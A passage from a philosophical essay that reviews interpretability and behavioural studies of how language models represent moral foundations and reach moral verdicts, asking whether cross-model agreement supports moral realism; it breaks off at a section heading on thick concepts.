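| Error theory | Allows it wherever something else could produce the shared belief | Learners with no human data and no need to cooperate arrive at our moral concepts |
| Expressivism | Allows it, and on Gibbard's account predicts it among people who need to coordinate | The same result as for error theory |
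| Street's constructivism | Predicts it among creatures with similar starting attitudes | Creatures with very different starting attitudes agree after reflection |
| Korsgaard's constructivism | Predicts it among agents who reason fully about what to do | Agents reason without error and still place no value on one another |

Models trained on human text could not produce most of the results in the last column, because their data already contain human attitudes and human solutions to cooperation problems. Artificial agents that learn only by interacting would provide a better test. If they developed something like fairness when *w* was 0.9 and lost it when *w* was 0.2, the payoffs would be enough to explain it. If they kept it even where it consistently lowered their payoffs, and nothing in their design or training favoured it, the explanation from cooperation would fail. A naturalist would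 then have some evidence for moral facts, though a non-naturalist still could not say that moral facts had caused the result.

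## Are moral concepts laid out alike in different models?

Realists and anti-realists can both accept that different models encode moral concepts in similar ways. Researchers can therefore test this claim, which is step 2 of the argument for realism, without settling whether there are moral facts.

Early work looked for a single moral scale, such as the one Schramowski and colleagues built in 2021 from BERT, an early language model. According to *Moral Association Graph* (Ramezani and Xu, 2025), their method takes BERT's vectors for actions such as killing and helping, finds the part of the space that separates right from wrong, and scores other phrases by where they fall. A score near 0 means a phrase is morally neutral, and a score near +1 or −1 means it is strongly moral or immoral. A single scale can't show how moral concepts are laid out, because cruelty and cheating could get the same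 score, so recent studies give each concept its own direction.

### Six directions in one model family

In Reblitz-Richardson's study, the directions for the six moral foundations, which include care and loyalty, point partly the same way. At a middle layer of the OLMo-2 1B model, their average pairwise cosine is 0.26. The average would be near 1 if the model had a single direction for anything moral, and near 0 if the foundations had nothing in common. As a control, Reblitz-Richardson used the same procedure to build six non-moral directions, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average pairwise cosine was only 0.013.

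The control shows that the procedure by itself does not make directions similar, but a cruder procedure does. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, instead of pairing each sentence with its own neutral sentence, the average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure. So we can't compare average cosines between studies that built their directions differently.

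One weakness of this control is that the six foundations are all kinds of moral concern, whereas tense and formality have no obvious connection. Six kinds of cooking or six kinds of misfortune would be a fairer comparison, since those also belong together. Another problem is that sentences about cruelty and betrayal are emotionally charged and their neutral partners are not, so the six directions could have emotional charge in common. Using misfortunes would help here too, because they are also emotionally charged. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this possibility but did not run the control that would test it.

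These cosines come from one model, but Reblitz-Richardson repeated the measurement in two others, OLMo-2 7B and OLMoE-1B-7B. OLMoE-1B-7B sends each piece of text through only a few of its many subnetworks. The average cosine stayed between 0.19 and 0.29 at every layer of all three models. This is only loose agreement, because two models can have the same average even if one places care next to sanctity and the other places it next to fairness. All three models also come from one laboratory, Ai2, and were trained on comparable text.

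The results for moral dilemmas are more specific. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on short scenarios in which two moral foundations conflict, such as one in which a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. If the model encodes that dilemma partly in terms of care and authority, the dilemma's direction should lie partly in the plane spanned by the care and authority directions. The table gives the average share of a dilemma direction that lies in the plane of its own two foundations, and in planes of foundations it does not involve.

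| Model | Own foundations | Other foundations |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 11.8% | 4.5% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 9.0% | 3.2% |

The ratio is between 2.6 and 2.8 in all three models, so they represent dilemmas in terms of foundations to about the same small extent. Most of each dilemma direction lies outside both planes, and some of that remainder probably reflects the difference in style between a story and a plain statement.

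Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of Moral Foundations Theory's split between individualizing and binding foundations at any layer of any of the models. But there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the predicted split had a one-in-ten probability of fitting best by chance, and the test could not have reached the usual significance threshold of one in twenty. Still, the predicted split never ranked higher than fourth of the ten at any layer of OLMo-2 1B, which does not support the theory.

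### Fourteen models from four families

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, covered a wider range, studying five foundations, leaving out liberty, in 14 models from the Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. These were seven pretrained networks, each in its original form and in a version trained further to follow instructions. For each foundation, the researchers collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios and used difference-in-means to separate them from scenarios where someone only breaks a social convention. They then tested the resulting direction on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

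All five directions separated the posts in all seven original networks, but only weakly. Separation can be measured by how often a post about the foundation scores higher than a non-moral post, which would be 50% by guessing. The median was highest for authority, at 61%, and lowest for loyalty, at 56%. These figures come from each network's best layer, and picking the best layer raises the score, just as it does when researchers compare kernels.

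Among the three Qwen2.5 models tested, the smallest, with 7 billion parameters, had the clearest moral directions. In the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the directions often pointed the wrong way in the middle layers. This doesn't fit the expectation that moral concepts converge as models grow, but three sizes in one family can't establish a trend.

Yu and colleagues also measured the distance between foundations by finding the direction from one to another and measuring how far it separated the Reddit posts about each. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, at 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations apart. Sanctity was far from the other foundations in 12 models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, authority was 0.82 from sanctity but 0.07 from loyalty. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory groups fairness with care.

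Twelve of the 14 models put fairness near authority rather than care. If each model were equally likely to do either, at least 12 would put it near authority less than 1% of the time. But the 14 models are versions of only seven networks, and both exceptions are versions of Qwen2.5-32B. Six of the seven networks therefore put fairness near authority, and at least six would do so by chance about 6% of the time. Even the seven networks are not independent, since three belong to the Qwen2.5 family and two to Llama.

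Comparing these layouts with OLMo-2 1B's gives some idea of whether they depend on the test sentences, because the two studies used different ones. The OLMo figures are cosines at one middle layer, so a higher number means the concepts are closer.

| | Yu and colleagues, 14 models | Reblitz-Richardson, OLMo-2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty and authority | Close in all 14 | The closest of all 15 pairs (0.33) |
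| Fairness | Closer to authority than to care in 12 | Slightly closer to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26) |
| Sanctity | Apart from the rest in 12 | Fairly close to authority (0.30) |

Two of the three patterns match, although the difference for fairness is small enough to be noise. The pattern for sanctity does not match, because sanctity was paired most often with care across OLMo-2 1B's layers. The closeness of loyalty and authority is therefore the most likely of the three to be shared by models from different laboratories. This may simply be because people often write about loyalty and authority when discussing the same subjects, such as armies, governments and families.

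Models also differ in which layers represent moral concepts. Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for individual features that align with the foundation directions. In two Llama models, the alignment was strongest in the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was high in the early layers, fell, and peaked near the end. In Qwen3-30B, it rose sharply only in the last layers they sampled. Comparing two models at the same relative depth could therefore make them look less alike than they are.

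Unlike most probing studies, this one also provides evidence that the models use the directions. Yu and colleagues added a foundation's direction to a model's vectors while the model answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's endorsement of that foundation's items rose roughly in proportion to the amount added. They again chose the layer where this worked best.

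### Easy to find but not prominent

*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) compared the internal representations of 23 language models with human moral judgments, and its results were less favourable. The models often failed to separate opposed moral categories, or to preserve differences in how typical cases are within a category. For example, beating a stranger is a more typical case of harm than forgetting a birthday. The study draws on prototype theory, which holds that people organise a concept around central examples and judge other cases by how typical they are.

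This is compatible with probes detecting moral foundations almost perfectly. A probe learns from labelled examples which direction to use, and it can succeed even if that direction accounts for very little of the variation between sentences. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by having an algorithm group OLMo-2 7B's vectors for moral sentences without labels. The groups' agreement with the foundations was at most 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The vectors encode the foundations, but the vectors for two sentences about loyalty are hardly more similar overall than those for a sentence about loyalty and one about care.

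Kernels built from whole sentence vectors are therefore a poor way to compare moral concepts. Two models could have very similar kernels for 500 moral sentences just because both separate the sentences that mention hospitals from those that mention money. Comparing the angles between concept directions avoids this problem if there are enough concepts.

### A thousand concepts in three models

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of this kind in *From Stories to Features*. They built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety. Seven pairs contrast compassion with cruelty and ten cover moral foundations, while others cover subjects far from morality, such as punctuality and debugging. For each pair, two language models wrote about 2,000 short stories in five languages and ten genres, half expressing one concept and half its opposite. Each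 story has a counterpart in the other half with the same setting and characters. The direction for a pair is again the difference in means between the two halves.

They then compared three models of similar size: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gemma-2-9b-it. In each model, they calculated the cosine between every pair of concept directions, 536,130 pairs in all. For every concept, they ranked the other 1,035 by similarity in each model and correlated the rankings between models, as in RSA. The median correlation was 0.987, and nine out of ten concepts had a correlation of at least 0.967.

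If the concepts' names were shuffled in one of the models, the correlation would be near zero, so chance cannot explain it. This correlation is the strongest sign of a common layout that includes moral concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues do not break it down by class of concept, so it does not show whether moral concepts are laid out more alike than others. Their examples suggest that they might be, since "setting boundaries" and "active listening" score above 0.994, while the mathematical concept "exact closed-form solution" scores 0.868.

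Those differences may have little to do with morality. A concept like betrayal is probably very similar to some concepts on the list and very unlike others, so small differences between models would rarely change its ranking of them. A technical concept may have cosines near zero with most of the list, so the same small differences would change its ranking. A fair comparison would use moral and non-moral concepts whose cosines vary equally widely.

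Much of the shared layout also comes from one broad contrast. In all three models, the largest dimension runs from concepts such as earning trust and collaboration to their opposites, such as breaking trust and sabotage. In Qwen3-8B, this dimension accounts for 24% of the concept vectors' total squared length and, by the study's figures, nearly 60% of the sum of the squared cosines in the table. The second share is higher because each cosine multiplies two vectors together, which gives the largest dimension more weight.

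Part of what the models share along the leading dimension is a contrast that also separates positive from negative product reviews. Scherbakov and colleagues took the direction from one-star to five-star Amazon reviews and found that it has a cosine of about 0.3 with the average concept direction, which closely tracks the leading dimension. That is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. The rest of the dimension could be more specifically moral, or it could be friendliness. The models must also share much finer structure, because agreement on one contrast would not produce a correlation of 0.987.

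### The same stories for every model

All three models encoded the same stories, which may explain much of their agreement. If the stories about mercy resemble the stories about forgiveness, any competent model will place mercy near forgiveness, regardless of the concepts it had already learned. The two story-writing models also worked from the same one-sentence description of each contrast, and one of them, Qwen3-235B, belongs to the same family as one of the tested models.

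Scherbakov and colleagues found that counting words and two-word phrases is usually enough to tell the two sides of a pair apart. Given one English story from each side, this method correctly identifies which is which 98.6% of the time for the median pair. For example, people say "sorry" when they admit an error but not when they hide one. The method is less accurate for some moral contrasts, at 72% for egoism and altruism and 83% for truthfulness and lying.

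To check whether the directions depend on such giveaway words, they replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place", then recalculated ten of Qwen3-8B's directions. Eight had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the original. The direction for "utilitarian push", one of the more theoretical moral concepts, changed most, with a cosine similarity of 0.78. So most of these directions do not depend on a few words, but they could still depend on other parts of the stories, such as the plots, which stayed the same.

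A better check would be to build the table of 1,036 concepts from word counts alone and see how well it matches the models' tables. If it matched nearly as well as the models match each other, most of the layout would come from the stories. Another check would be to calculate one model's directions from the stories Qwen wrote and another model's from the stories DeepSeek wrote. Scherbakov and colleagues have published all the stories, including about 500 from each writer for each side of a pair. That should be enough, because in their tests directions from two separate sets of 128 stories had a cosine above 0.9.

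Directions from one writer's stories sorted the other writer's stories almost perfectly. This shows that the directions work on new texts, but not that the layout stays the same. A direction can sort stories well long before it stabilizes. With only eight stories on each side, the directions already sorted well, but two directions for the same pair had a cosine below 0.5.

Reblitz-Richardson's work gives a hint of what happens when the texts are independent. In OLMo-2 7B, Reblitz-Richardson recalculated the foundation directions from 30 scenarios that psychologists had published years earlier. The old and new directions for the same foundation had cosines between 0.07 for authority and 0.21 for liberty, so changing the sentences changed the directions a great deal even within a single model. Much of this change must be noise, since there were only five scenarios per foundation. And because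 all moral directions share a common component, the new direction for care might match the old one for fairness nearly as well as it matches the old one for care. Comparing mismatched foundations would show how much of the agreement is specific to each foundation.

### Across languages

Models trained on different languages share less training data. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) compares three BERT models of the same design, one trained only on English, one only on French and one only on Chinese. Each model encoded *The Little Prince* in its own language. The researchers found the rotation that best aligned two models on half of the sentences, then tested it on the other half. The correlation averaged 0.115 above that of untrained models, rising from 0.054 above in the first layer to 0.154 above in the later middle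 layers. English and French matched best.

This figure is much lower than 0.987, but the two are not comparable because Zada and colleagues matched single sentences, whereas Scherbakov and colleagues averaged over a thousand stories a side, which removes most of the noise. Zada and colleagues' result shows that models can share some structure without sharing a language. However, it is not specific to moral concepts, and the problem of shared test material remains because the three versions of the story are translations of one text.

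Other studies compare languages within a single model. *The Straight and Narrow* (2026) used probes for moral foundations in English and Chinese and found what it calls a "shared yet different moral subspace" in the middle layers. As a rough guide to the size of such a difference, the Mandarin stories in Scherbakov and colleagues' data shifted a direction by 9 to 12% of its length relative to the other four languages, across all their concepts. But a single network that handles both languages is likely to reuse the same directions for both, so these results are weak evidence that separate models trained on English and on Chinese would learn the same moral concepts.

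The broadest survey of languages has the same limitation. In *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, Wang, Qin and Liu (2026) used two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R-large, to encode the words for 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. For each language they ranked all pairs of words by similarity, then correlated the rankings between languages. The overall correlations were low, about 0.09 in mBERT and 0.07 in XLM-R-large.

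| Group of concepts | mBERT | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|
| Social and cultural | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Nature and motion | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Shuffling the concepts 2,000 times never produced correlations this high in any group, so even the lowest correlation is above chance. The opposite order might have seemed more likely, since customs vary more from place to place than rivers and birds do.

However, the social and cultural group mixes words of evaluation with others, such as colours, numerals, tools and words for time. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which words for number and quantity matched across languages better than words for natural kinds did, so the numerals alone might raise the group's score. Wang and colleagues' study therefore doesn't show whether "good" and "bad" have the same neighbours in Icelandic and Marathi. One of its results does bear on moral practice. In both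 models, the social and cultural meanings of two languages differed more the further apart their speakers live, even after allowing for how closely related the languages are. Meanings related to nature and motion did not show this pattern. Neighbouring peoples may have borrowed ideas from each other, or they may live in similar circumstances.

### Comparisons with the brain

In *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* (2025), Karami, Zandi and Hatami compared several mid-sized language models with human brain activity. The moral foundations were easiest to tell apart in the models' middle layers. The layout in those layers best matched activity patterns in the posterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the brain toward the back. These layers also predicted how wrong people judged acts to be.

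They report that the models' layout follows the hierarchy in Moral Foundations Theory. Yu and colleagues found that it does not, as did Reblitz-Richardson. The studies used different scenarios, models and measures, any of which may explain the conflict. Until someone runs the same scenarios through all the models, the theory's two clusters are not an established feature of how models encode morality.

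Zada and colleagues' brain results are more detailed, but they also don't concern morality. The researchers used existing brain scans of 113 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, French or Chinese. A method trained to predict English speakers' brain activity from the English model's vectors also predicted French and Chinese speakers' activity at the same points in the story. It worked in nearly the same regions and was only slightly less accurate.

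Models learn about morality from what people write, so a match between models and the brain is less impressive than it would be if the two had learned separately. If the way the brain organises moral concepts influences how people write about them, a good model of that writing should pick up some of the same organisation, whether or not there are moral facts.

Brain research can help separate moral from emotional content, though. *Brain-wide representation of social knowledge* examined how people represent personality traits, and distinguished a trait's social desirability from its emotional tone. In many regions, brain activity was more informative about desirability than about emotional tone. The layout of the traits in the language model GPT-2 also matched activity in language areas of the temporal lobes. Researchers could try the same separation on the models' leading dimension, using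 cases where moral and emotional content differ. Examples include grief, which is unpleasant but not a fault, and a successful fraud, which is wrong but may thrill people who haven't discovered it.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies gives each model different texts and compares how well the models agree on the layout of moral concepts with how well they agree on a matched set of non-moral concepts. Such a test could use 20 kinds of wrongdoing, such as theft, betrayal and neglect, and 20 kinds of misfortune, such as floods, illness and bereavement. Like wrongs, misfortunes are upsetting and belong to a common category, but they need not be anyone's fault, so they would control for both emotion and shared category. Twenty concepts give 190 pairwise angles, compared with 15 for six foundations. Two groups of people, working separately, would write the texts.

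The scores in this table are invented. Each is a correlation between two tables of angles.

| Comparison | Wrongdoing | Misfortune |
|---|---|---|
| One model, two sets of texts | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Two models, one set of texts | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Two models, two sets of texts | 0.75 | 0.50 |

When both models are given the same texts, as in Scherbakov and colleagues' study, they agree almost perfectly about both wrongdoing and misfortune. With separate texts, they still agree well about wrongdoing but much less about misfortune. Comparing one model with itself across the two sets of texts shows how much of the drop comes from the texts alone. In this example, the models would share something about wrongdoing that neither the stories nor emotional charge can explain. If both columns had fallen to 0.50, the models would agree no more about wrongdoing than about misfortune.

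Researchers would also need to calibrate the scores by shuffling the concept names within narrower groups, such as violence and deceit. To show that models are converging, rather than just similar, they would have to repeat the test with weaker and stronger models. The three models in Scherbakov and colleagues' comparison are all about the same size.

Even then, models could share a layout of wrongdoing because their training texts overlap. Using models that each learned from a single language, like those of Zada and colleagues, would reduce this problem if native speakers wrote the test texts from scratch instead of translating them.

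## Do models with similar moral concepts reach the same moral verdicts?

Models that organize moral concepts in similar ways can still disagree about whether an act is wrong, or call it wrong for different reasons. A moral realist who thinks models have learned moral facts therefore needs more evidence than similar concepts, because moral facts include which acts are wrong, and verdicts are judgments about that.

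A simplified example shows how shared concepts can lead to opposite verdicts. In a standard thought experiment, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and pulling a lever would divert it to a side track where it would kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger in front of it. Suppose two models permit an act if this score is above zero:

*a* × (net lives saved) − *b* × (1 if the act uses a person as a mere means, otherwise 0).

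Both models have *a* = 1, but *b* is 2 in the first and 6 in the second. Pulling the lever uses nobody as a means, so both models score it 4 and permit it. Pushing the stranger scores 2 in the first model and −2 in the second, so only the first permits it. We can't infer *b* from their agreement about the lever, because any positive *a* gives the same verdict there.

Usama and Chang found that models' later layers are less alike than their earlier ones, which would be consistent with this explanation. But studies of verdicts mostly use closed models, so outsiders can't read the models' vectors to check how similar their concepts are.

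### The stranger on the footbridge

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 on 100 scenarios, including both trolley cases. All five models permitted pulling the lever, and only Gemini 3 Flash permitted pushing the stranger. Its justification was that saving five lives produces more well-being than saving one. The other four answered that pushing would use the stranger as a means or violate the stranger's rights.

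Gemini 3 Flash also stood out in a much larger study. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models on 20 dilemmas, each with one option that follows a moral rule and another that breaks a rule or harms someone for the greater good. The models rated how acceptable each option was under 24 phrasings, and Huang converted the ratings into a score from −1 (following the rule) to +1 (the greater good). On one dilemma, which is set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash scored +0.99, while the average for the frontier models was −0.67. Gemini 3 Flash also favored the greater good in this dilemma when it answered in its own words.

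This looks like a stable difference in weights. Gemini 3 Flash doesn't favour breaking rules in general, since it scored −0.98 on a Robin Hood dilemma, close to the other models' scores. The difference also isn't typical of Google's models, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored −0.73 on the Rwanda case.

### When the wording changes the answer

Other disagreements between models may come from how researchers ask the question. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often answered "no" when Huang asked whether it approved of a course of action, and "no" again when asked whether it opposed the same course. It scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 means always answering "no" to both. A researcher who asked only one of the questions could mistake this habit for a moral position.

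The underlying judgment was easier to measure when Huang let models state a decision in their own words. They committed to one course of action in 97.5% of about 23,000 answers, and those decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the graded ratings.

The order of the options can matter too. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations were of seven kinds, such as physical harm and disloyalty. After averaging over all the tests, four of the five models had nearly the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Most people in an earlier study also ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad.

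The individual sets of choices showed little of this agreement. In 24 of the 60 sets, no single ranking fitted the model's choices, because the model judged A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. In 26 of 30 comparisons, presenting the same pairs in reverse order changed the ranking or where the choices were inconsistent. In one of these comparisons, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in the original order and the second least bad in the reverse order.

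Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artifact, which seems too strong. Averaging over both orders is a normal way to cancel an order effect, and seven items can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so four models with nothing in common would be very unlikely to produce such similar rankings. The models probably share a tendency that is often too weak to settle a particular choice. The study also used answers the models gave before any reasoning, which might have made the answers less consistent.

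### Differences between developers

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six companies to rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). A representative sample of Americans had already rated the same descriptions. On average, the models were harsher than the public about violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient about violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models.

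Models from the same company tended to give similar ratings. For almost every company, the more capable models differed more from the American public, giving less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty.

Kirgis measured how far models were from people, which doesn't establish that capable models are converging on a morality of their own. Models can all move away from the public in roughly the same direction without getting closer to one another. The models still ranked the kinds of violation in roughly the same order as people did, so the differences mostly concern how much each foundation counts. Kirgis suggests that acts of loyalty often conflict with honesty, which developers train models to value, but the study can't show where in training the differences arise.

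### One model in six languages

Even a single model can reach different verdicts in different languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One of its four test sets used moral judgments collected from speakers of each language. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models' verdicts scored 0.75 against those judgments in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

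The reasons varied less across languages. Farid and colleagues had another model classify the explanations that Qwen3.5-27B, their best performer, gave for its verdicts. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences, was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties was the most common.

So the same model can reason in a similar style and reach different verdicts. However, "utilitarian" is a broad label, and two people who both judge actions by their consequences can disagree about what those consequences will be. Low scores in Hindi might also reflect the model's weaker Hindi rather than different values.

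If a model had absorbed each community's morality along with its language, its verdicts should vary most between languages on questions that depend on local circumstances. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared moral ratings in nine languages for 15 scenarios that depend on local institutions and nine that do not. The ratings varied no more between languages for the first group than for the second.

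In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's answers in many languages with international surveys of what people consider justifiable. The model's answers differed less between Western and non-Western countries than people's did, though this varied by topic. The model condemned bribery and tax cheating almost uniformly, and more harshly than people did. On questions such as abortion and divorce, its answers clustered around values typical of Western countries. On political violence, its answers varied more from country to country than people's did.

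Models can also give uniform answers because they have learned little. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer et al., 2025) measured how likely five small, early models, including GPT-2, were to describe various acts as right or wrong in different countries. The variance between countries was 0.004 to 0.021 for the models, compared with 0.075 in the World Values Survey. But the models also rated the acts as justifiable on average, whereas the people surveyed mostly did not, so the models' uniformity is better evidence of how little they had learned than of a shared morality.

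### The same verdict for different reasons

The same moral verdict can rest on different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of people and several models on 500 short moral cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority in 88 to 89% of cases.

In one case, someone who is supposed to pay at a toll booth refuses, saying "I stole this car." All three people who judged the case rejected the excuse, and so did every model. Two of the people labeled the excuse irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model labeled it morally wrong. The models responded to the theft, not to how the excuse related to the duty. Across all the cases about duties and excuses, people's most common explanation was "irrelevant" and the models' was "morally wrong."

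Machidon and colleagues also asked for the principles behind a judgment, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises. The table shows the average overlap between two sets of chosen principles, calculated as the number of principles in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Type of case | Two people | Two frontier models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongdoing | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
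| Duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |

The overlap between the principles that people and models choose is low, but not much lower than the overlap between two people. The frontier models choose the same principles as one another much more often than people do, even though different companies built them.

This is more encouraging for realists than agreement on verdicts alone, since it suggests that the models respond to the same features of a case. But the models chose from a fixed list, and their stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the verdict. The models might also share a style of explanation. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared the considerations that people and models raised in 500 dilemmas. For every model in its main comparison, points that only people raised were more often about consequences, harm or benefit, while points that only the model raised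 were more often about practical wisdom or how to frame the problem.

### Easy and contested cases

The evidence that models agree on easy moral cases, where people also agree, is stronger than the evidence that they disagree on contested ones. Disagreement on contested cases would weaken the argument from convergence, because agreement on those cases would be the most informative.

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users judge whether someone behaved acceptably. They rewrote the posts to make them harder for models to recognise, then asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given. They measured the gap between the share of people and the share of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable. The gap was small where nearly everyone agreed, but rose to about 0.34 for GPT models where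 people were almost evenly divided.

A gap like this can appear even when the models agree with one another. If a model always gives the human majority's answer, the gap is 0.05 when 95% of people agree and 0.45 when 55% do. The gap grows because the model gives the same answer every time while people are split. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger models show the same tendency in dilemmas about self-driving cars, where they follow average human preferences but their answers hardly vary.

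When Russo and colleagues pooled the answers of different models, the gap between the models' answers and people's was still about 0.3 in the most divided cases. If people split 50–50, the pooled answers must have split roughly 80–20, so the models agreed with one another much more than people did. Some of this agreement may be shared leniency, since even the best models often defaulted to one verdict in these cases, usually "acceptable". The models also drew on a narrower set of values. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people.

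In Madur's results, at least four of the five models agreed in about 94 of the 100 scenarios. All five agreed on 79. On the other 21, agreement was close to chance, at 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but low agreement was guaranteed because Madur defined the contested cases as those on which the models disagreed. Five models form ten pairs, of which six agree in a 4–1 split and four in a 3–2 split. An average of 5.4 pairs agreed in these 21 cases, so about 15 of the splits must have been 4–1. If the models had chosen at random, the average for cases without a unanimous verdict would have been 4.7.

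A better test would use human disagreement to decide which cases are contested. Huang's data allow a rough version of this test because an earlier study asked people about most of the same dilemmas. The table shows how many of the ten models leaned toward the greater-good option at each model's highest tested reasoning setting.

| Dilemma | People who chose the greater-good course | Models leaning toward it |
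|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | about 20% | 0 of 10 |
| Lifeboat | about 34% | 9 of 10 |
| Tax | about 35% | 4 of 10 |
| Rwanda | about 41% | 1 of 10 |
| Sahara ransom (omission version) | about 56% | 10 of 10 |
| Rope ladder | about 71% | 6 of 10 |

Across 11 of Huang's dilemmas, about eight of the ten models took the same side on average, whether people were closely divided or not. The models were nearly unanimous on the Rwanda and Sahara cases, where people were closely divided, but split on the tax and rope-ladder cases, where people had a clearer preference.

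The sample is small, some of the dilemmas are versions of the same story, and none is as easy as a case of gratuitous cruelty. Some of the models' leanings were also very slight, but models can still agree on cases that divide people.

### What imitation predicts

Sceptics can explain why models agree on easy cases. If nearly everyone who writes about torturing animals for fun condemns it, a model that imitates them will condemn it too. Realists expect the same verdict, so these cases hardly help decide between the two explanations. Madur points out that models may even have memorised the usual answer to well-known cases such as the lever.

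Agreement on contested cases is harder to explain by simple imitation. A model that imitated a divided public should give divided answers, but the models in these studies mostly favored one side. Developers' later training could explain this, because it teaches chat models to answer consistently and may push different companies' models in the same direction. Researchers could test this by giving each model the same dilemmas before and after that training. If the one-sided agreement appeared only afterwards, it would be better evidence about developers' choices than about moral facts.

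When models disagree, a realist can reply that scientists disagree about hard questions too. Geologists argued for about half a century over whether continents move, even though the question had a correct answer all along. This is a good reply to anyone who takes disagreement as proof that there are no moral facts, but it doesn't make the disagreement evidence for realism. Measurements of the sea floor eventually convinced most geologists that continents move, so a realist would hope to see moral disagreements narrow too as models reason better.

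There is little sign yet that reasoning makes models agree more. When Madur turned on the models' reasoning modes, average agreement on the 21 disputed cases rose from 5.4 to 6.7 pairs out of ten. But some rise was likely anyway, because Madur had selected those cases for their low agreement in the first round. Reasoning also produced a dissenter in four cases that had been unanimous, and overall agreement barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.79.

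Imitation is least able to explain cases where models agree with one another but disagree with people. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, a seller claims to deserve a customer's recommendation for having sold him a nice truck. All the people who judged the claim found it reasonable, but all three frontier models rejected it. In Huang's lifeboat dilemma, nine of the ten models leaned toward a course that only about a third of people chose. Neither case is strong evidence for realism. Only three people judged the truck case, and the models may have interpreted "deserve" more strictly than people do. In the lifeboat case, several models were almost neutral, and at the lowest reasoning settings only six of the ten leaned the same way. A realist would need many clearer examples, and some reason to think the models were right when they disagreed with people.

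## Does agreement on what is cruel or brave bring agreement on what is good?

The verdict studies mostly used general terms such as "wrong" and "acceptable". People also judge acts with more specific words, like "selfish", "cruel", "rude" and "brave". Calling someone selfish is usually a criticism, but it also implies that they put their own interests ahead of other people's. Someone who lies to protect a friend may act wrongly without being selfish.

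In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams called concepts like these "thick" and contrasted them with "thin" ones such as good, right and ought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, he thought applying a thick concept is both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". For example, whether a rescue was brave depends on how dangerous it was, and its bravery is often a reason to admire it.

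Models could learn to recognise cruelty partly from facts about pain and intention, so thick concepts might seem to suit the argument from convergence. If cruelty is bad by definition, two models that classify the same acts as cruel already agree on some of what is bad. But if its badness is a separate matter, they could classify every case the same way and still differ on whether cruelty is bad, or make no evaluation of it.

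Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that a description can settle an evaluation. She thought that if a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect, it would be inconsistent to deny that it is rude, and calling it rude condemns it. Critics usually reply with a parallel argument that uses a word whose evaluation many people reject: a dance is an overt sexual display, so it is lewd, so it is bad in some way. Many people accept the premise and reject the conclusion without contradicting themselves. Foot compared people who accept the description but avoid the word to someone who won't call dried plums prunes. That comparison supports the step from "sexual display" to "lewd", but not the step from "lewd" to "bad".

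### Can we split "cruel" in two?

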